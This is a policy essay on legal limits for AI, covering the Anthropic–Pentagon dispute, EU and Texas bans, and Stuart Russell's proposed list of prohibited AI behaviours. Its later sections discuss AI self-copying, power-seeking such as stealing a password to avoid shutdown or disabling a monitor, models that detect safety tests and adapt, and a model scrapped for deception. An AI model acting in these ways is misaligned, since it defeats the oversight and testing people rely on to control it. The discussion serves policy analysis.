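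Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from a later court opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to add the words "any lawful use" to its AI contracts. On 24 February, the day Anthropic's new scaling policy took effect, he met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept a term allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on 26 February. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The designation also stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

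OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within a day or so of the deadline. The published terms allow all lawful purposes but bar its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After public criticism, OpenAI announced an added term against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance with data bought from commercial sellers. The department thus accepted from OpenAI something close to a limit it had punished Anthropic for insisting on. But the military still obtained a frontier model on broader terms than Anthropic would accept. A company that refuses a use, even at serious harm to itself, may not prevent that use if a competitor will supply the same thing.

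Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two separate legal powers. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction in March and a final ruling on 27 August. According to CNN's account of the ruling, quoted in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026), Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic in violation of the First Amendment and had denied it the process that the Fifth Amendment requires. The Pentagon remained free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*), but it could not punish the company for refusing its terms.

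On 25 September, however, the appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on the other designation, which the department had made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing authorised functions, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court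 would probably agree to rehear the case.

Neither case will settle whether the military may use AI for the two purposes. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Judge Lin wrote that questions about surveillance, autonomous weapons and the extent of lawful use were "not for this Court to answer in this litigation". If Anthropic wins, the ruling will protect a supplier's freedom to refuse such uses.

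### When "lawful" sets no limit

A contract that permits all lawful uses forbids only what the law already forbids. Wittes (2026), in the Lawfare column *The Situation*, notes that "mass surveillance" is not a term of American surveillance law. Intercepting Americans' communications in bulk without warrants would be plainly illegal. But the government may film everyone who approaches the Pentagon and match their faces against images of known terrorists, and Wittes knows of no law against filming road traffic from aircraft or satellites. Agencies can also use commercial brokers to buy bulk data they could not otherwise obtain, a practice the Cato Institute wants Congress to stop. The labour of sifting such data used to limit its use, but AI removes much of that limit without any change in the law.

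The position on weapons is similar. The Pentagon has a policy requiring human judgement in the use of force, but the department can rewrite it. Congress has gone further on nuclear weapons, with language in the defence authorisation act for 2025 to preserve "meaningful human control" over launch decisions. OpenAI says that its contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen it. Any gaps in those laws and policies at signing would remain.

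The Pentagon's best argument is that the government should fill such gaps. *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Castro, 2026) reports Hegseth's position that the government, not the vendor, should determine lawful military use. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. If every supplier set its own conditions, the armed forces would have to follow many different sets of private rules, and a commander might discover in the middle of an operation that the software would not carry out an order. This is a serious objection to letting Anthropic make the rules, but not to a statute, because Congress is also elected. Castro concludes that limits on military AI belong in statute and doctrine. He adds that if the government can remove safeguards through pressure over a contract, people will treat them as negotiable.

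Wittes supported Anthropic's lawsuit and called the government's action "a gross abuse", but he thought the company had drawn its lines badly. Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons because he thought present systems were not reliable enough. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence and offered to help with research on them, so better technology could remove his reason for this line. Wittes also suspected that the line had little practical effect, since the military was not using fully autonomous weapons of the kind Anthropic had in mind.

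The line on surveillance had real consequences and was harder to define. Taken literally, a ban on mass surveillance of Americans would be too broad, because it could cover vaccination records or cameras around a military base, but a ban limited to communications would be too narrow to prevent a giant DNA database. Wittes proposes to prohibit the covert bulk collection of any kind of data about Americans without a warrant or other legal process, while leaving the government free to analyse whatever data it has lawfully acquired. A legislature could turn that into a workable rule, but the rule would permit analysis, the part of surveillance to which AI adds most.

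Bills in Congress would address both limits. The AI Guardrails Act, which Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced in March 2026, would restrict the Pentagon's use of AI for domestic surveillance, for killing without human authorisation and for launching nuclear weapons. An older bill, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, would stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court's permission to collect. The House of Representatives passed it in April 2024, but the Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

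### The ban on torture and the ticking bomb

A statute would take the decision away from both the company and the department, but officials can come under pressure too. Such pressure has severely tested the ban on torture. The United Nations Convention against Torture, which the United States ratified in 1994, allows no justification for torture, not even war or public emergency. An American statute makes torture abroad a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison, or by death if the victim dies.

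The standard challenge to the ban on torture is a thought experiment. The police have caught a terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, and only torture will make him reveal its location before it explodes. Most people feel some pull towards torturing him. If they agree that he should be tortured, they seem to have accepted that the ban is not absolute and that the only question left is how many lives justify an exception.

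The ticking bomb example assumes things that a real official would not know: that the prisoner is the right person, that the bomb exists, that he will tell the truth in time, and that nothing else will work. If an official were 70% sure of each, and the four were independent, the chance that all were true would be only 24%. Someone can admit that they would torture in the imagined case and still want a law without exceptions, because the law has to govern every case in which officials believe they face a ticking bomb. An agency that may torture in an emergency also has to train people and prepare methods in advance.

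Israel's experience suggests how such an exception can spread. In 1987 an official commission allowed the security service to use "moderate" physical pressure on suspected terrorists, based partly on the ticking-bomb argument. By 1998 the human rights group B'Tselem estimated that the service was torturing about 85% of the Palestinians it interrogated. Anthropic's exception also widened, though only in its wording, from a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe to any competitor with weaker safeguards.

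In *Torture and Positive Law* (2005), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron gives a further reason for keeping the ban on torture absolute. He calls the ban an archetype, a rule that stands for a principle running through a whole body of law. The principle here is that the law does not govern through brutality. If lawyers weaken the ban, they also weaken the rules around it, such as those against police beatings and coerced confessions. Waldron is also suspicious of demands for an exact definition of torture. He accepts that a taxpayer has a legitimate interest in knowing exactly where the line falls, but sees no such interest when a man asks how roughly he may treat his wife before it counts as abuse.

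The usual case for precise rules is weaker for some limits on AI than for others. A company has no legitimate interest in knowing how much help its model may knowingly give a novice trying to build a biological weapon, but it does have one in knowing how much virology the model may teach, since most of that knowledge is useful. A law on AI would therefore still need a clear boundary for teaching virology. Limits on AI may also depend more heavily on exact drafting than the ban on torture did, because that ban had more than a century of shared moral conviction behind it before 2002 and few limits on AI have comparable support.

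Lawyers in the US Justice Department weakened the ban on torture by narrowing its definition. In a memorandum to the White House on 1 August 2002, written largely by John Yoo and signed by Jay Bybee, they did not deny that torture was illegal, but argued that physical pain counted as torture only if it was as intense as the pain of "organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death". They took this wording from laws on health benefits. They also argued that the interrogator had to specifically intend such pain, and that the statute could not restrict interrogations the president ordered as commander in chief. Finally, they argued that an interrogator might plead necessity as a legal defence, as in the ticking bomb scenario.

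A second memorandum of the same date approved ten techniques, including waterboarding, for one CIA prisoner, Abu Zubaydah. The agency believed he was withholding information about coming attacks, and it waterboarded him at least 83 times that month. The Senate Intelligence Committee later found that the CIA had used its harsh techniques on at least 39 prisoners, and that its claims to have stopped plots this way were inaccurate. The agency disputed the finding about its claims.

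### What the law adds to a promise

The memoranda strongly support the main objection to the argument from pressure, which is that a state can reinterpret, suspend or repeal its own limits. A hard legal limit may therefore only move the decision from a company under pressure to a government under pressure. Lawmakers always keep some control over the laws they make, but a law can still be much harder to abandon than a promise, depending on what the legislature, the courts and the public can do to protect it.

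Anthropic needed only its own board's approval to withdraw its pause commitment. California's SB 53 requires the company to follow its published framework but lets it rewrite that framework. The Bush administration would have needed a public vote in Congress to repeal the torture statute, and it did not try. Its lawyers instead worked around the statute in secret, because CIA officials wanted written assurance that nobody would prosecute them. The statute, though badly weakened, was therefore still affecting what officials dared to do.

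Legislators can also repair a limit after others have weakened it. In 2005 Congress banned cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of any prisoner in American custody, and in 2015 it restricted interrogators in every agency to the methods in an Army manual. During his 2016 campaign Donald Trump promised to bring back waterboarding and worse. The interrogation programme did not return in his first term, partly because of these laws and probably also because his defence secretary opposed it. But legislators can yield to pressure too, as New York's did when they removed the bar on risky AI releases before it took effect.

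Courts let someone other than the government decide what a limit means. In 1999 Israel's Supreme Court held that the security service had no authority to use physical pressure. An interrogator who used force in a genuine emergency could plead necessity at a later trial, but nobody could authorise it beforehand. This keeps the rule general and places the risk of misjudging an emergency on the person who breaks it. A law on AI could treat a developer the same way if it broke a limit to stop a greater disaster, although a trial would come too late if the developer was wrong and the harm was irreversible.

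However, courts can act only if someone can bring a case. The CIA held its prisoners in secret jails, and American prosecutors never charged anyone for using the techniques the lawyers had approved. Judges may also defer to the government on national security, as the majority in Washington did in Anthropic's case. A limit on military AI would be especially vulnerable to both problems, because people under surveillance might never find out they were being watched.

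Publicity did more than the courts to undo the 2002 definition, which the government could not defend in public, but did not by itself end the interrogation practices it had supported. Newspapers obtained the main memorandum in June 2004, soon after photographs of abuse at the Abu Ghraib prison appeared, and the Justice Department withdrew it that month. The replacement, published in December, rejected the narrow definition of pain. But the department's lawyers added in a footnote that they did not think their earlier conclusions about particular techniques would change, and in May 2005 they approved waterboarding again in further secret opinions.

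Companies can also publish changes to their rules. Anthropic published its new policy with its reasons, and critics could immediately compare it with the old one. But those critics could do little except complain, whereas people who object to a government's reading of a statute can sometimes sue, and legislators can overrule it. To do either, they need to know what the reading is. A statute that limits AI could therefore require the government to publish any legal opinion that narrows the prohibition, withholding only the technical details that would themselves be dangerous.

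## Laws that forbid uses of AI

The longest list of binding AI prohibitions in force is Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025. It originally banned eight practices:

- manipulating or deceiving people in harmful ways
- harmfully exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation
- social scoring
- predicting that a particular person will commit a crime, solely from a profile
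- scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education
- using biometric data to infer traits such as race, political opinions or sexual orientation
- live face recognition and similar remote identification in public places for law enforcement

*Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a guide from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, stresses that the Act prohibits practices rather than technologies. A company may sell face-recognition software, but its customers may not use it in any of the eight ways the Act lists. All eight prohibitions are binding, but they vary in how clearly they define in advance what is forbidden and how much they leave to judgement.

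### Three bans, element by element

To prove harmful manipulation, an authority must show four things. The system must use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person must make a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause significant harm to somebody, or be reasonably likely to.

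Suppose an online shop's chatbot falsely tells a customer that only one coat is left, and he buys it. The first three elements of the ban are arguably present, but a wasted €80 is probably not significant harm, so the case falls under ordinary consumer law. If the same trick led him to put his savings into a worthless investment, the ban would probably apply. Nobody has fixed the line between the two. In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission advises authorities to consider how severe, lasting and reversible the harm is. In one of its examples, a chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, and the Commission does not count the stress and discomfort they may feel as significant harm. This suggests that a benefit to the user can affect what officials call harm, but a company cannot defend a harmful system by pointing to its benefits for other people.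 The larger weakness is that a company may not know beforehand whether the ban covers its product. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the ban's wording means.

The ban on predicting crime applies only when AI is used to assess a person's risk of committing an offence based solely on profiling or personality traits. The Commission's example is a police force that predicts terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime, and it generally does not cover forecasts of where burglaries will happen. The word "solely" is more precise than "significant harm", and no official can waive it, but that precision also makes the ban easier to design around. A supplier could add one more input, such as a past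 arrest, and argue that its software no longer relies only on a profile. An authority would then have to judge whether the arrest makes any real difference to the score.

Live face recognition has the most elaborate exceptions. Police may use it in public places where strictly necessary to find missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent an imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack; or to find suspects in listed serious crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

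A police force can use these exceptions only if its country has passed a law that allows them, and that law may be narrower than Article 5. The force must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. A judge or an independent authority must then authorise each use as necessary and proportionate, and limit how long it lasts, where it takes place and whom it targets. In an emergency the police can start first and apply within 24 hours, but if the judge or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the results.

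Within the three purposes, Article 5 works like a licensing scheme, in which someone weighs the benefits of each use against its harms. For any other purpose it is a hard legal limit, so no judge can authorise live face recognition to catch a shoplifter, however useful it would be.

Most of the other bans also contain a standard or an exception. Employers may infer emotions for medical or safety reasons, and social scoring is illegal only if it leads to bad treatment that is disproportionate, unjustified or unrelated to the setting the data came from. The ban on scraping faces is the simplest of the eight because it has no test of harm, no exceptions and no authorisation procedure. An authority only has to decide whether the scraping was untargeted and was meant to build a recognition database.

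### Uses just outside the bans

Practices exempt from a ban are usually still regulated. As the Future of Privacy Forum explains, the Commission expects most systems that fall under an exception in Article 5 to count as "high-risk" under the Act. Their providers must then manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. Data protection law also applies to nearly all of these systems, because they process information about people.

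| Banned | Similar use outside the ban | What governs the similar use |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting crime solely from a profile | Estimating the risk of reoffending partly from a criminal record | High-risk rules and data protection law for police |
| Identifying faces in a street live | Searching recorded footage later for a suspect | High-risk rules, generally with authorisation within 48 hours, and data protection law for police |
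| Social scoring | Credit scoring | High-risk rules and limits on automated decisions in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) |

Because flexible oversight applies to whatever a ban leaves out, legislators can more safely draw the ban narrowly. Those who worry about credit scoring, for example, do not have to extend the ban on social scoring to banks.

Only part of that oversight is in place, however. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules for these uses from August 2026 to December 2027. The ban covers only identification without significant delay, so it does not apply to a police force that searches footage an hour after recording it. The Act's safeguards for later searches do not apply until December 2027, so data protection law has to regulate them until then.

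The GDPR can also cover some of the conduct that Article 5 of the AI Act bans. Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and charged police to search them. Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million under the GDPR in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024, all before the AI Act's ban on scraping applied. Clearview has no office in the EU and disputes that EU law covers it. The new ban raises the maximum fine but does little to make a company without European assets pay.

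### A ninth and a tenth ban

Around the turn of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to digitally undress real women and, in some cases, children in photographs. None of the AI Act's eight bans plainly covered such images. In January the European Commission opened a formal investigation under other EU digital law, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, lists further investigations by two British regulators and the Irish data protection authority.

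A bill to amend the AI Act was already going through the EU institutions. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 was mainly meant to simplify the Act and delay the high-risk rules, and it left Article 5 unchanged. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by another law firm, Cuatrecasas, reports that in March 2026 the Council, where national governments negotiate, added to its position a ban on "nudifier" apps and AI-made child abuse material. The European Parliament added a similar ban at the same time. The resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July, and its new prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026.

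One ban covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material, except where national law recognises a right to handle it, as it may for police investigators or testers checking that a system will not produce it.

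Nobody may sell an AI system whose intended purpose is to make such material. A general-purpose image generator is banned only if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. Users break the law only if they set out to make the material.

Hardly anyone thinks that a benefit could justify child abuse images, but an unqualified ban on AI systems that can produce them could have outlawed every general-purpose image generator, since none can fully resist jailbreaks. The legislators therefore combined a rule for nudifier apps with a standard for all other systems. The preamble explains that safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. This lets the duty tighten as filters improve, without another amendment, but regulators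 will have to decide for each system what failure rate is acceptable.

The new bans applied about eleven months after the Grok scandal. That is fast for EU legislation, and it was possible partly because a suitable bill was already under negotiation. The Commission can add some high-risk uses to the Act by itself, but only new legislation can change the bans in Article 5. The Commission must also review those bans every year. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the first of these reviews, records that most governments present at a meeting in May 2025 saw no need for changes, because they had almost no experience of the existing bans. Ten months after that meeting, governments were asking for a new ban. Nudifier apps had been around since 2019, but governments acted only once a scandal on a large platform made the harm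 impossible to ignore.

In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, objects that legislators rushed the new bans and bypassed the annual review. Despite the haste, the final text is more detailed than either institution's position. But the objection has some force, because a systematic review might have caught other gaps. One government had suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware that could harm critical infrastructure. The Commission thought that other EU laws seemed to cover the danger sufficiently and marked the idea for further monitoring.

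An eleven-month gap is painful but tolerable for most harms, especially if other laws apply meanwhile, but it would be much too long if the first case were a catastrophe. A list of bans can serve as a backstop against catastrophe only if legislators ban the act before anyone commits it, or if officials have emergency powers to cover the gap.

### The enforcement record

A company that breaks one of the bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide yearly sales, whichever is higher. A company with $60 billion in yearly sales would risk up to $4.2 billion, more than twice the maximum for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. The threat of fines is weaker for governments, because each member state decides how far its authorities can fine its own public bodies. The bans on predicting crime and on live face recognition are aimed mainly at police forces.

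A year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any action under Article 5. The Forum says authorities could enforce the bans from August 2025, when the provisions on fines began to apply, but the Commission gives the date as August 2026, when most of the powers to investigate took effect. Many governments also missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the Act. In March 2026, the official list of national contact points had only eight entries for 27 countries (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

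The European Commission's AI Office now enforces the rules for AI systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, and for those inside very large online platforms and search engines, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). National authorities handle most of the rest, and some countries divide the work further. Ireland's draft law would split enforcement of the bans among existing bodies, including its central bank, workplace regulator, media regulator and data protection authority. No authority appears to have imposed a fine under Article 5 in the first four months of full enforcement.

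The lack of enforcement cases has several possible explanations. Companies may have withdrawn forbidden products before February 2025, in which case the bans worked without any cases. Perhaps nobody in Europe was selling social scoring. Or violations may be common but no one is looking for them, which is plausible for a period when most countries had no listed contact point. Counting fines cannot distinguish between these explanations, but inspecting a random sample of employers and police forces would help, as would surveying products that companies dropped or redesigned. The lack of cases is also a problem in itself, because no court has yet interpreted the term "significant harm".

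Hungary came close to testing Article 5 in 2025. That March, its parliament in effect banned Pride marches and let the police use face recognition to identify people who commit petty offences, such as attending a banned march. Article 5 does not allow live identification for petty offences, but the Hungarian police compare still images with a database, and it is disputed whether they do this quickly enough for it to count as live. By most estimates, more than 100,000 people marched in Budapest that June, and the police announced afterwards that they would not punish participants. If the police had used the system on the crowd, a Hungarian authority would have been the first body responsible for enforcing Article 5 against its own government.

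### Texas and the test of intent

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, also forbids particular uses of AI, but most of its bans depend on what the developer or deployer intended.

| | EU, Article 5 | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Aim or effect of distorting behaviour, with significant harm | Intentionally aiming to incite self-harm, violence or crime |
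| Sexual images | Intended purpose, or foreseeable outcome without adequate safeguards | Sole intent of producing child abuse images or unlawful deepfakes |
| Social scoring | Applies to everyone | Applies to government bodies |
| Maximum fine | €35 million or 7% of turnover | $200,000 for a violation that cannot be corrected, and up to $40,000 a day for a continuing one |
| Chance to correct | No guaranteed period, though the AI Office may accept binding commitments | 60 days after notice from the attorney general |

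A test of intent protects developers who act in good faith. A company that builds a general-purpose model knows that it does not mean to incite suicide, and it does not have to predict how a court will interpret "significant harm". Bans of this kind rarely cover harmless conduct, but they miss much of the harmful conduct when the danger comes from carelessness. For example, a developer might release an image generator without any filters, knowing that some customers will use it to produce child abuse images. The Texas ban would not apply, because producing those images was not the developer's sole intent, but the new European ban probably would. Intent is also hard to prove, since most of the evidence is in a company's internal messages.

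The law's penalties are also weak. If a company corrects a violation within 60 days of notice and confirms this in writing, the attorney general cannot sue, so the first offence may cost nothing. A $200,000 fine is trivial for a large developer unless it commits many violations. The law's intent test would be almost useless against catastrophic risks, because the developers of frontier models do not intend catastrophes.

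### Twenty jurisdictions compared

Similar choices appear in much of the world. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers nineteen countries and territories and the EU, none of which is home to a frontier developer. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, the researchers used the same terms to search each jurisdiction's official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' publications for measures on general-purpose AI. They read 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills, in the original or in translation. For most entries, they used a language model to suggest a classification for each provision, which a researcher then checked. Outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

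One paper counts 127 prohibitions, of which 90 forbid a use, 24 forbid a capability and 13 forbid a harmful result. The total includes official guidance and bills that have not passed, so far fewer bans are in force. About half of the prohibitions on use are binding, compared with a fifth of those on capabilities.

The prohibitions mainly cover conduct that was already illegal or regulated, such as child abuse, manipulation and violations of human rights. Schwab and colleagues attribute this to the legal tools available. If a criminal code already forbids images of child abuse, legislators can cover AI-generated images with a short amendment, and the police already know whom to investigate. Legislators have no such foundation for a ban on models that evade human control. Schwab and colleagues found only one prohibition on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and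 none on offensive hacking.

Part of that gap comes from the method. The researchers left out military and national security law, as well as general laws that do not mention AI-specific harms, so a law against building a biological weapon by any means would not be counted. The sample also excludes the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models. Even so, a general weapons law like the American one would probably not apply to a developer who did not know its model had helped someone build a weapon. The study therefore offers good evidence that governments can extend familiar bans to AI, but very little evidence about whether they can agree on new ones for the worst dangers.

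Schwab and colleagues also recorded whether each prohibition specifies a way to detect violations. Of 39 absolute prohibitions, 27 specify none. Conditional prohibitions specify one more often, because they mostly belong to regulatory systems that already have supervisors, as in the EU, where the researchers class 90% of the prohibitions as conditional. Criminal laws seldom specify who should look for violations, since that is the job of the police, so someone may still be looking for violations even if the law doesn't say how to detect them. But police rely heavily on victims and witnesses to report crimes, and a person whom an AI system has secretly profiled may not know there is anything to report.

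### Whether exceptions legitimise what they allow

Some campaigners think a ban with exceptions can make it easier for governments to adopt the technology it restricts. When EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, Ella Jakubowska of EDRi objected that they had, for the first time, taken steps to legalise live face recognition in public places across the EU. Many countries had no law on the subject. The Act now gives their governments a list of acceptable purposes to copy, and a minister who wants the technology can tell parliament that it meets European standards.

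Police may rely on an exception in Article 5 of the Act only if their national parliament has passed a law that allows it, and parliaments remain free to ban live face recognition completely. The exceptions do not override data protection law or any other prohibition.

Britain has no such ban, and police in London and elsewhere have used live face recognition for years under their general powers, with no statute that lists the permitted purposes. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had used it unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The police rewrote their policies and continued to use it. Evidently, a government that wants the technology can adopt it without a list of exceptions like the European one.

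A complete ban on live face recognition might have been better than either, but it probably could not have passed. The European Parliament voted for one in June 2023, and national governments rejected it. The legal objection is therefore weak. The political objection is harder to dismiss, because a list of approved purposes could make hesitant governments more willing to buy the cameras. A law on dangerous models could have a similar effect if companies came to treat everything it did not forbid as officially safe. For live face recognition, at least, the effect should become visible, because police must notify regulators of each use and the Commission must publish yearly reports based on the national totals.

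## Laws that would forbid behaviours of AI systems

The bans in Europe and Texas mostly restrict what people do with AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wants a law that lists things an AI system must never do, whoever asks for them. Before releasing a system, its developer would have to show with high confidence that it will not do any of them.

### Russell's proposal

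Russell proposes a list of prohibited behaviours because he cannot define safety for AI. In an interview with Handelsblatt, *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), he says safety is fairly easy to define for an aircraft but hard to define for AI. In his testimony to the US Senate, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), he explains that nobody knows how to write a criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human existence. Legislators can still prohibit obviously unacceptable behaviour, such as a system copying itself, breaking into other computers or defaming real people. A system that does none of these things could still be dangerous, so he regards the list as a minimum.

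Developers would have to show before release that their systems meet the requirements, and withdraw any system that later violated them. Russell made both demands in his testimony of July 2023 and again that December, in his *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) for a Senate forum. Proof before release matters most for harm that nobody can undo. Someone defamed by a chatbot can sue, and the provider can take the chatbot offline, but withdrawing a system achieves little once it has copied itself to computers around the world. Russell also suggested fining the developer 10% of its annual revenue, as Taylor (2023) reports in *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can’t agree*. A company with $60 billion in annual revenue would pay $6 billion, compared with at most $4.2 billion under Article 5 of the EU's AI Act.

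A ban on use leaves the system as it is and punishes people who misuse it, usually afterwards, but a ban on behaviour applies even when the user means well. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, Russell and eight co-authors give the example of an AI agent that spies on people through webcams to carry out a legitimate request. The user has asked for nothing illegal and may not know how the agent did it, so a law aimed at users would probably punish nobody. Russell would also make the developer show that its system will not break the law, whereas under Article 5 an authority has to show that a company has broken it.

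Europe's new ban on AI-made sexual images makes providers responsible for safeguards but does not require a regulator's approval before release.

### Which behaviours a law can define

Russell and his co-authors want each prohibition to be clear enough to measure, to cover only severe harms that society plainly rejects, and to apply in the same way everywhere. They admit that several of the prohibitions they propose do not meet these criteria. Countries define defamation and discrimination differently. Whether advice on a weapon is effective depends on what the user intends and already knows, so the same answer might be useless to a novice but decisive for a trained virologist.

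Copying itself without approval is easier to define. Engineers can check a computer's records to see whether a system has copied the file that holds its weights, and where it sent the copy. Seeking power is much harder to define. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* suggests defining it as an action that gives a system "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". But an agent that books business trips may need to open accounts, save its customers' preferences and install software, as a competent human assistant would. All of these steps make the agent more capable later. The word "substantially" excludes some of them, but a system could still gain a lot of power through many small steps.

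The same post recommends that policymakers and experts set one boundary for conduct that is definitely acceptable and another for conduct that is definitely not, then work through cases until the grey area between them is negligible. The invented cases below show how this might begin.

| | Clearly acceptable | Grey area | Clearly unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying itself | The developer's staff start 1,000 copies of a model to serve customers | An agent told to finish a job quickly starts ten copies of itself to share the work | A system sends its weights to an outside server and hides this |
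| Seeking power | An agent asks for access to a file it needs | An agent persuades a manager to give it access to all the company's files in case it needs them | An agent steals an administrator's password so that nobody can switch it off |

Legislators could settle the grey case of copying, and most cases like it, by letting an agent start copies only on its developer's servers, up to a number set by the customer. A decision about the manager's files, by contrast, gives little guidance on an agent that earns money or saves computing time for later. The post's alternative is a list of special cases, which might forbid a system from using a password without permission or disabling a monitor. Such rules would be workable, but a system could gain power in ways that nobody had listed.

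A law's wording matters even when it forbids copying. The post's definition also covers self-improvement without approval, which is harder to identify than copying and which some bills would forbid separately.

Courts usually narrow the grey area of a law over many years, as people bring cases. Under Russell's proposal, much of this work has to happen before release, because a developer cannot prove that its system will obey a law if it is unclear what the law forbids. A cautious developer would also train its system to keep well away from any remaining grey area, so the system would refuse some harmless requests.

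Taylor quotes a NATO official, David van Weel, who warned that rules based on today's AI would be obsolete in two years. This is a serious problem for limits on computing power, but less so for limits on behaviour. Breaking into a hospital's computers will still be recognisable as a break-in even after developers build models quite differently.

### How much testing would prove

Suppose a developer has a clear definition and tests its system n times without a failure. If the system fails with probability p on each test, and the tests are independent, the chance of n clean results is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05,

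upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 / n.

The last column of the table assumes a product that receives ten million requests a day of the kind that could go wrong.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

To show a failure rate below one in ten million, the developer therefore needs about 30 million tests without a failure. If one test fails, the developer needs about 47 million in total. This is feasible for short questions that software can mark, because 30 million tests at one cent each cost $300,000. But if each test is a long task during which an agent might try to break into a computer, and each costs $10, the total is $300 million. The developer would also have to repeat the tests after every significant change to the model.

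Russell would set stricter limits for worse harms, according to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), a summary of a webinar. He might accept a system that impersonates a human once a month, but for human extinction he suggests a limit of perhaps a one in 100 million chance per year. Testing alone cannot show that a system meets the extinction limit, because by the same formula it would take 300 million years of operation without a failure.

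Aircraft engineers have a similar difficulty. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) cites a requirement that certain failures should not be expected in the entire lifetime of all aircraft of one type. Nobody can test that directly, so engineers combine tests of the parts with knowledge of how the parts interact, and design the aircraft so that no single fault causes a catastrophe. AI developers cannot yet do this for a language model because they do not understand well enough how it produces its answers.

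The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real use. In December 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's news feed *AI safety* relayed a warning from OpenAI that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, 30 million clean results may be almost no evidence of how it treats customers.

A failed test can give a developer good reason to stop a release, even though testing cannot give a regulator the assurance that Russell wants. In autumn 2026 OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that it was deceptive and otherwise departed from what its developers intended. "I think it's about time," Russell told The Information, in *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*.

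### Deliberate attacks

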